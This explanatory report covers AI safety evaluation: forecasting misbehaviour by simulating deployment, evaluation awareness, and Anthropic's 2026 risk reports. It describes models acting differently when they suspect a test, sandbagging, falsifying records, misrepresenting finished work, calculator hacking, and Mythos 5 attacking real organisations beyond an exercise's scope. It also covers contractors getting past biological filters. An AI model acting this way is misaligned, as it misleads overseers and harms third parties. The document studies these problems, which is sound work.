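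Calculator hacking was useful to the study because it was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in these four models' ChatGPT conversations. They found that their automated audit would have caught it in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before release. They acknowledge that this is limited evidence, since it concerns one fairly common behaviour. The analysis was also retrospective, so they already knew about the behaviour.

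An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour, which fits the third hypothesis. The supporting statistical argument assumes the audit catches every new fault that appears at least ten times in the sample, and one success with calculator hacking is weak evidence for that assumption.

The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking was much less accurate. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Such an underestimate is dangerous because it made the fault look almost cured when it had become three times as common. The team was already tracking calculator hacking, so this was not a failure of coverage like the one with GPT-4o.

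### Was the simulation wrong, or did users change?

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running an extra simulation in which the model answered messages from its own real conversations.

Any gap between that simulation and GPT-5.4's real behaviour must come from the environment or from chance, since the model and the conversations are the same. To measure the effect of changed conversations, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users with its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users. Only the conversations differ in this comparison.

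Imperfect simulation of the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, a difference they say they have since removed. This would plausibly have a particular effect on calculator hacking, which consists of misusing a tool. The researchers also note that the two kinds of error sometimes point in opposite directions, so an accurate forecast may be partly luck.

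This is encouraging, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what its users will do. But Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about models with very different abilities or tools.

In the median category, the rates varied more from week to week for a single model than they changed from one model to the next. The researchers conclude that it may be better to sample only the most recent conversations. However, OpenAI also changed system prompts during these periods, so users were not the only source of the drift. For GPT-5.4, the researchers checked the forecasts against two weeks of use, starting a week after release, so it is unknown how accurate the forecasts would have been after six months.

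### Simulating tools

Agents make this harder. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. To replay the task exactly, the researchers would need every file and website as it was at the time. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage they are trying to predict.

Their solution is to have a second model simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model produces the output the command would probably have given. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave the second model a record of what happened in the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool outputs, and read-only access to network services.

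To test how realistic the simulated runs were, they showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time without the extra material, but 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Even if a judge can't tell simulated tasks from real ones, it might be missing a difference that matters to the agent, especially since GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools. Comparing misbehaviour rates is more convincing. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that GPT-5.4's rates in simulated coding tasks roughly matched its real ones, within the margin of error.

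However, Williams and colleagues note that the record of the original task helps less when the new model takes a different path from the old one. The simulated tools therefore have the least information to draw on when an agent tries something no earlier model tried, which is the behaviour developers most need to know about.

### Can outsiders do it with public conversations?

Outside researchers can't see users' private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with the chatbot. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are old by the standards of the field.

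Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is too unreliable for judging a single category. Still, an average error below threefold is surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old, and suggests that ordinary chatting has changed less than one might think.

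*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports fuller results, covering two more models. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The old chats elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although no 2023 model behaved that way. But in the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled chats contained at most two user messages, so they poorly represent long tasks with tools.

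External auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Without that reasoning, the average error in the misalignment categories rose modestly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two agreed almost perfectly. They suggest the rankings may agree because both mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up, and not the serious misconduct that Petri is meant to provoke. They also worry that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model,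 so this does little to rule out that bias.

### What the method can't detect

Simulated conversations can't reliably reveal rare catastrophes. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages, and a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not show up in a simulation of one million. Researchers could lower the limit by deliberately sampling riskier conversations and then correcting for that choice. This won't help with a danger that arises only from a new tool, because no old conversation contains a request to use it.

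The method also depends on the accuracy of its graders, which the published error rates don't measure. The same grader produces both the forecast and the "real" rate. If it overlooks half of all harassment, it will do so before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study therefore tests whether the simulation reproduces what the grader finds in real use. For deception, the grader's accuracy often depends on the model's written reasoning revealing its intent. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

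The sample contains only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. People with something to hide may well prefer a temporary chat, so the true rates for some kinds of misuse could be higher.

Williams and colleagues all work at OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can repeat the study's main analysis without the private conversations. Other AI companies could test the method on their own data, and the researchers encourage them to check how well public conversations predict their models' behaviour.

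### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI published more forecasts in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which appeared on April 23, two days after the researchers first looked at GPT-5.4's outcomes. The card calls the method experimental and warns that some estimates have significant biases. For example, the simulation predicted more fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was causing false alarms. In simulated coding tasks, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, nearly always in minor ways. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated existing work as its own, or took action when the user had only asked a question.

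By July OpenAI was more confident. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts about as much disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's new flagship, as from GPT-5.5. It predicts that disallowed sexual content will rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies on mental health will fall by roughly 40%. OpenAI now compares one simulation with another, which should cancel out some of the bias. But its threshold for a significant change would flag about one category in ten even if nothing had changed, and OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories at once.

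The forecast predicted an increase in violations involving sexual content, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.8% on the standard tests, marginally better than GPT-5.5's 94.4%. OpenAI judged that the predicted increase did not materially change the model's overall risk, and released it. Publishing the rate in real use would show which method was more accurate.

The GPT-5.6 card reports a median simulation error of 1.2-fold, measured by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5. This leaves out any error from changes in what users ask, so the figure can't be compared directly with the study's 1.5-fold.

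OpenAI writes that it could not fairly check the forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. For harassment, it forecast 56 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it expected no significant change between the two models. Most of that drop almost certainly comes from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment. The company says it will prioritise being able to check its forecasts in future system cards. To do that, it will have to keep the old simulation and its graders running, or recalculate the old forecasts whenever it changes either.

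## Models that recognise a test

Models are far more likely to recognise that they are being tested when given a standard test than when given a replayed conversation. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness". It threatens external validity because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer before release than it proves to be afterwards.

Researchers can measure three things: whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked, whether it mentions a possible test in its reasoning (the text it writes before it answers or acts), and whether it behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested. Only a change in behaviour makes the test results misleading, but it is also the hardest to measure, so most published figures cover the first two.

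### How awareness distorts a failure rate

Suppose that a developer's tests match real use in every other respect. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model believes it is in a test, and b the share of real tasks in which it believes the same. Let m₁ be its failure rate when it holds that belief and m₀ its failure rate when it doesn't. The test then gives a failure rate of am₁ + (1 − a)m₀, while the rate in real use is bm₁ + (1 − b)m₀. Subtracting one from the other gives

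real rate − test rate = (a − b)(m₀ − m₁).

A model might suspect a test in 80% of test runs and 5% of real tasks. If it never fails when it suspects a test and fails 5% of the time otherwise, the developer will measure a failure rate of 1%, while the rate in real use will be 4.75%.

The gap is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. For example, a model that recognises every test but behaves the same regardless causes no error. If the model behaves worse when it suspects a test, m₁ is larger than m₀ and the test overstates the danger.

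### How often models notice

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was an early systematic study of models' ability to recognise a test, and its title states the main finding. Co-author Marius Hobbhahn recalls in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, a model in earlier tests had raised the possibility that it was being tested. He saw significantly stronger signs of this awareness in o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model.

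Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to label each transcript of GPT-5.2's work as a test or real use. An automated monitor searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will score or oversee the task, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test.

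| Measure | Standard tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detection figures are less alarming than they look. The detector relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A model that recognises a maths competition question doesn't necessarily suspect that anyone is checking its honesty. The detector was also shown the whole transcript and asked directly whether it came from a test, whereas a model in the middle of a task may never consider that question. Its false alarms were often reasonable, since many came from users who were informally testing ChatGPT or wanted help with schoolwork.

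The effect on a failure rate depends on which measure goes into the formula. With detection, a − b is about 0.94, so tests would hide nearly all of any difference in behaviour. With spoken awareness, it is only about 0.01 for one group of alignment tests and 0.27 for the other. The true value is probably between the detection and spoken-awareness figures, because a model can suspect a test without saying so.

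In simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones, so deployment simulation seems to avoid most of the problem in ordinary chat. Agents are harder to simulate convincingly, because an inconsistency in a simulated tool's output can reveal the simulation, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges. Later models may also recognise a simulated environment that earlier models did not.

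### Why awareness is rising

Models can learn to recognise tests without being trained to do so. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined successive versions of o3 from a stage of training that rewarded it for solving hard tasks, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tests. Metagaming, or reasoning about how one is being tested or scored, also increased in tests where the length of o3's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend. A plausible explanation is that working out how a task is scored helps a model score well.

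Training against bad behaviour can also make a model more aware that it is being tested. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, training o3 not to scheme (pursue hidden aims by deception) reduced scheming but raised evaluation awareness from 2.3% to 4.5%. Some of the reduction may therefore come from the model getting better at spotting tests for scheming. The same source reports that evaluation awareness grows steadily with size across 15 open models. It also reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model's evaluation awareness was so strong.

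The measured rate of test recognition depends heavily on how recognition is defined, as two figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 show. Before Anthropic released the model in November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested a version of it. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic's own figure is 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

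Anthropic's 43% is a narrower measure than the 96%, which counts cases in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each test transcript, and an automated judge scored it from 1 to 10. The 43% is the share that scored 6 or more, meaning the judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this seemed to have shaped a concrete choice.

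Even so, Anthropic's figure can't be used to work out how to adjust the safety results. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, rightly complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. In terms of the formula, Anthropic has published something close to a, but not m₀ − m₁.

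OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that future Astra models will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes its approach. He may be right, but we can't infer from a trend in awareness which direction the models' behaviour will change in.

### What happens when researchers change the belief

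To find out whether awareness of a test affects behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It identified internal features (patterns of network activity that correspond to concepts) that had grown stronger during training, including one for fake or suspicious content and another for rationalism and AI safety. Longterm Wiki reports that when Anthropic suppressed such features, the share of tests in which the model voiced awareness fell from 80% to between 0 and 40%, depending on the features, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1 and 9%.

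This is the best evidence here that awareness of being tested can make a model look safer than it is. A developer who saw only the original result would have reported no misbehaviour. But a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content may also be less careful in general, so reduced awareness may not explain the whole increase. The 9% figure is also not a forecast for real use, because alignment tests put models in unusually difficult situations.

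Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite pattern in an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measures whether an agent respects a warning it comes across during a long task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

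All six models did worse in the test. Their success rates were between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower than in real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models voiced awareness in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real cases. (The rates for real cases are far higher than the 0.018% for ChatGPT, perhaps because Hsu and Arnesen chose situations that resembled the test.)

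The model's success depended on what it thought the test was for. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page that an agent will read. A good agent ignores such instructions. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for prompt injection will therefore ignore the warning, and may do so because it is trying to pass the test.

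Those two percentages alone don't prove that the guess changed the behaviour, since the test cases that look most like attacks may also be the hardest. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the model. Telling it that it was in a test made no significant difference. Its success rose substantially when they told it the right objective and fell substantially when they told it a wrong one.

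This result does not show that awareness is harmless, because the models already voiced awareness in most test runs and telling them about the test gave them little new information. Anthropic's experiment removed awareness instead, which is more relevant to predicting real use. The two results are compatible. A model that suspects a test can easily behave correctly when the right behaviour is obvious, but the same suspicion may lead it to the wrong answer when the test's purpose is unclear.

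The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, OpenAI reports that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. A developer could reasonably use such a test to choose between two versions of a model without treating the score as a failure rate.

### Does awareness undermine an earlier assessment?

Suppose that a company releases a model after reassuring alignment tests, and researchers later discover that the model recognised most of them. One might argue that the assessment is now invalid. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

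1. The company inferred from good behaviour in tests that the model would behave well in use.
2. The model believed that it was in a test much more often during the tests than it does in real use.
3. This belief made it behave better.
4. The improvement was large enough to hide a risk that the company would not have accepted.
5. The company has no other evidence that would justify the release.

If all five are true, the assessment no longer supports its conclusion, though the model might still be safe.

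Discovering that a model recognises tests shows at most that its beliefs differ between tests and real use. It may not show even that, because a high rate of awareness during tests doesn't establish how often the model suspects a test in real use. The discovery also has to concern the same model as the assessment. The 43% rate for Mythos 5.2 isn't a reason to reject an assessment of Mythos 5.1, which has its own, lower rate.

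#### Awareness need not change behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3's metagaming often occurred alongside misbehaviour. In one test, the model fills in a private survey and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. During training, it reasoned increasingly about oversight and reward, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Hsu and Arnesen's results are even less favourable to the argument that models behave better when they recognise a test, because their models did better in real use than in the test.

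This reply refutes the claim that a model's awareness of being tested automatically invalidates an assessment. It is weaker against the more cautious claim that awareness may have improved the results and the company can't rule this out. Since the company asserts that the model is safe, it should have to show that the effect is small, rather than assume so after the Sonnet 4.5 experiment.

The size of the effect also matters. If a behaviour that never appeared in the tests has a true rate of 2%, the overall judgement might still hold for exaggerated praise of a user's essay, but almost certainly not for an agent that deletes other people's files.

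#### Silence does not prove unawareness

A model can be aware of a test without saying so, so a company cannot fully defend its assessment by pointing out that the model rarely mentioned a test, or by discarding the runs in which it did. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that, in a test that tempts the model to falsify records, an early version of o3 engaged in metagaming (reasoning about the test itself) in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. For the released version, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the test.

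Researchers can also easily miss test awareness that a model puts into words. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be checking its work, and the researchers spotted this only through extensive manual review. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

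A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so low rates of stated awareness only weakly support an assessment. They aren't evidence of concealment either, because a model that never considered the test wouldn't mention it. Examining the model's internal activity may help distinguish the two cases, although the tools for doing so are imperfect.

#### Bad behaviour in a test still counts

A model's awareness that it is being tested does not weaken all test results equally. It is unwise for a developer to dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model knew that nothing in the test was real, as an incident in July 2026 shows. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions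 beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that the people were simulated may therefore have been more an excuse for the attacks than their cause. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

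Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The formula supports this recommendation because b is not zero. Hsu and Arnesen's models voiced suspicion of a test in up to 23.5% of the real cases, so a model that behaves badly when it suspects a test may also behave badly in real cases that it suspects are tests.

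#### Tests of ability are less affected

A model that recognises a test can pretend to be honest until the test ends. Recognising the test can't easily raise its capability score, though, because the model still can't solve an equation that is beyond it. It can lower the score if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

There is some evidence of sandbagging, though it is limited. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a question-and-answer test in which o3 learned that a high score would stop its deployment. The released version misbehaved in 10.8% of runs, up from 1.7% before safety training. During the earlier training on hard tasks, the model's awareness that it was in an alignment evaluation also rose in this test, but not in a version where a low score would stop deployment. In OpenAI's ordinary capability tests, this awareness stayed at zero throughout the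 same training. Capability tests may therefore be fairly reliable as long as the model sees no reason to fail. That is harder to guarantee for tests of dangerous abilities, since a model may know that high scores lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected for similar reasons.

How much a model's awareness of being tested weakens a risk assessment depends on what the company argued. If the company argued that the model could not cause a particular harm, and its testers worked hard to draw out the model's full ability, discovering that the model recognised the tests changes the assessment fairly little. The discovery matters more if the company argued that the model could cause the harm but would not, because that argument depends on tests of tendency, which awareness affects most. As models become more capable, it will be harder to argue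 that they cannot cause harm, and more assessments will have to depend on tests of tendency.

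## Anthropic's revised risk estimates for its Claude models in 2026

At the start of 2026, Anthropic rated three of the four catastrophic risks it tracks as very low. By August it had raised its rating for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. It had also decided that its February rating for biological and chemical weapons was already too low when published.

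The ratings appear in Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling the most severe risks. The first *Risk Report*, from February 2026, focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic expected to publish a report every three to six months, covering all its models, including those that only its own staff use.

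| Risk | February rating | Main grounds | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Very low but not negligible | Alignment tests, experience with earlier models, limited ability to deceive | Still very low but "higher" in April, low in August |
| Automated research | Very low | A survey of 16 employees | Outside reviewers found the evidence inadequate |
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Very low but not negligible | Filters that block dangerous answers, and other safeguards | Anthropic corrected the February rating to low |
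| Novel biological and chemical weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Judgement that the model could not yet help well-resourced groups | Anthropic redefined the threshold |

"Sabotage" here means a model with wide access inside an organisation tampering with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous long-term goals and that it could not deceive people well enough to invalidate the evidence for this. The first claim depends heavily on the second, since a model that had such goals and could deceive its testers would pass the same tests.

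### A survey of 16 people

The weakest evidence in the February report concerned automated research. The fear is that AI could speed up science so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or that an AI with dangerous goals of its own could use the same ability. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

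METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined this argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated (the model scored too high for them to measure further progress), so Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

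Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result after the follow-up was that 15 of the 16 thought the model would probably not meet the threshold.

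Even if every employee surveyed had chosen the most reassuring option, "unlikely", the result would not have shown that the risk was very low, because "unlikely" meant any chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 45%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model required a higher safety level, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure. However, METR's own trials with software developers had made it doubt that people accurately judge how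 AI affects their work.

METR also found a gap in the reasoning. A survey about whether AI could fully replace researchers can't rule out dangerously fast progress, because AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing them all. This could happen if models ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction.

Asking employees has some merit because they had at least some contact with the model in the kind of work the risk concerns, which a benchmark only imitates. Most of the survey's faults were failures of internal validity, and Anthropic could fix them with more respondents, finer-grained answer options and neutral wording.

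METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. Months of public use are good evidence about a model, but Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it decided to release Opus 4.6.

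METR published two versions of the review on May 8 and recommended the original, which assesses the February report as it stood on April 27. The "Updated Review" takes into account corrections that Anthropic planned to make, including one to its description of the survey, and so drops two of METR's objections. Recommending the original was sensible, because the updated version gives a more favourable verdict on a text that Anthropic was going to change in response to the review. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

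### Mythos Preview and the 24-hour review

By then Anthropic had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the February report did not cover. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on April 7, rated the risk from the new model's misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Anthropic's method was to consider separately how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt was to succeed. In symbols, the probability of harm is

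P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

Alignment tests, training records and early internal use provided evidence about whether a model would attempt harmful actions, and the company's monitoring and security provided evidence about whether it would succeed. Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, which lowers the likelihood of an attempt. But it was also better at working round restrictions, and staff supervised it less. Both raise the likelihood that an attempt succeeds, so a model can be more dangerous than its predecessor even if it behaves better.

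Anthropic also reasoned that because earlier models had shown no sign of dangerous hidden goals in use, a similar model probably had none either. It gave this argument less weight than before because the increase in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the increase between previous releases.

Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before expanding its internal use to work that would take a human specialist hours or days. It later said that the most concerning behaviours appeared only in the monitored use that followed the review.

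More computing power only partly compensates for a short test. If an agent does something alarming at random, on average once per 1,000 hours of work, Anthropic could run 100 copies for 24 hours and have about a 91% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. But if the behaviour appears only after an agent has spent 30 hours on one project and run into repeated obstacles, the same test would never show it, because no copy would work that long. In the weighted sum Σ p(x)m(x), such a test gives every task longer than a day a share of zero, whatever its failure rate.

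Length may be only part of the explanation. A model can finish some jobs in an hour that would take a person a day, so a one-day review can include fairly large tasks. In real use, colleagues give a model messier instructions, working credentials and access to systems that nobody prepared for a test. Each of these could bring out behaviour that a review misses, and a longer review in an artificial environment would not necessarily reveal it.

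A 24-hour review is still worth doing because it can catch common and obvious faults before hundreds of people rely on the model, but it provides much weaker evidence that rare faults are absent. Internal use can serve as a longer test, and here it found what the review had missed. However, that test carries risk. The April assessment was mainly about harm inside Anthropic, such as a model tampering with safety research or hiding flaws in code, and employees are already exposed to that danger when they use the model widely.

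Anthropic also admitted errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview. For example, it screened training tasks for flaws that would reward bad behaviour, but had not measured how well the screening worked and knew that the screening had missed some flaws. The company did not think the errors posed significant risks with this model, but thought the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

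### The corrections of April 10

Anthropic revised the April update three days after publishing it and listed the changes in a log. The rating stayed the same, but two of the changes narrowed claims that had been too broad.

In the original version, Anthropic wrote that it would need faster progress to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". In the revised version, it described only a path to "significant improvement" on the kinds of failure already identified in Mythos Preview. This is a much weaker assurance, because a company may know how to reduce the faults it has found without knowing how to prevent those of its next model.

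The other correction clarified that Anthropic had red-teamed only one key component of the system that monitors training. Someone who read the first version could have thought that the whole system had withstood an attack. Both corrections fixed descriptions that had overstated existing evidence, and did not reflect new findings about the model.

### Did Anthropic discuss Mythos too late?

Critics have argued that Anthropic discussed Mythos's risks later than its own policy required. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company first had Mythos-class models in February. The April update therefore appeared at least 38 days after Anthropic first had such a model.

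The April report was early by the ordinary schedule of one report every three to six months. The complaint makes sense only if a shorter deadline applied to a new and much stronger model. The date internal use began also matters, since a company may have a model for some time before its staff start to rely on it. Anthropic has since changed the rules, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8.

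Amodei defended Anthropic's handling of Mythos in his statement, which answered broader criticism of the company. Anthropic did not make these models generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, and he thinks it probably lost a significant part of its lead over competitors by waiting. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic rushed the model to market, but it doesn't answer the complaint about timing, because the April update was about what the model might do inside the company. Until April 7, the only published Risk Report covered a weaker model.

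### 133 million exchanges without filters

Anthropic published its next full assessment, the August 2026 *Risk Report*, on August 14. It covers events up to July 15 and contains the correction to the February rating for known biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. It first released models with these filters in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from then until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges.

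The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never reached the people and programs that review suspicious conversations. Outside companies had hired the contractors, and many of those companies had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated kind of attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of them.

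After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Employees read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with both legitimate and potentially dangerous uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

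This is reassuring, but it has two weak points. First, nobody read the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag, so the result depends on how much the model missed, which can't be determined from the published counts. Second, employees read only a sample of the red-teaming transcripts, although Anthropic thought an attacker could have hidden in that role. If the 30 transcripts they read came from the 378 flagged ones, finding no misuse is compatible, at 95% confidence, with misuse in as many as about 35 of the 378. The true number is probably far lower, since most red-teamers who make dangerous requests are just doing their job. Still, reading the other 348 would have been a small task for a company of Anthropic's size.

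After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed another failure on the same platforms, where a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it. According to The Next Web, nobody took the model itself or reached customer data.

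Anthropic has raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low, because its original assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company had published that assessment while the filters were off.

### Errors about a model and errors about its safeguards

The February rating was wrong because Anthropic was mistaken about where its safeguard filters were running. The company had correctly assessed Opus 4.6's knowledge of biology, and it may also have correctly measured how well the filters worked where they were running.

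A small gap can matter a great deal when a filter is otherwise good. Let c be the share of dangerous requests that pass through the filter, and d the share of those that it blocks. The share that gets through is

1 − cd.

As an illustration, if the filter blocks 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, then 1% get through when it checks all of them and almost 2% when it checks only 99%. The one-point gap in coverage nearly doubles the leakage, although the filter would still block 99% in every test. The real effect could be worse, since people with bad intentions look for unprotected routes. It could also be smaller, as it seems to have been here, if hardly anyone whose requests went unchecked wanted to do harm.

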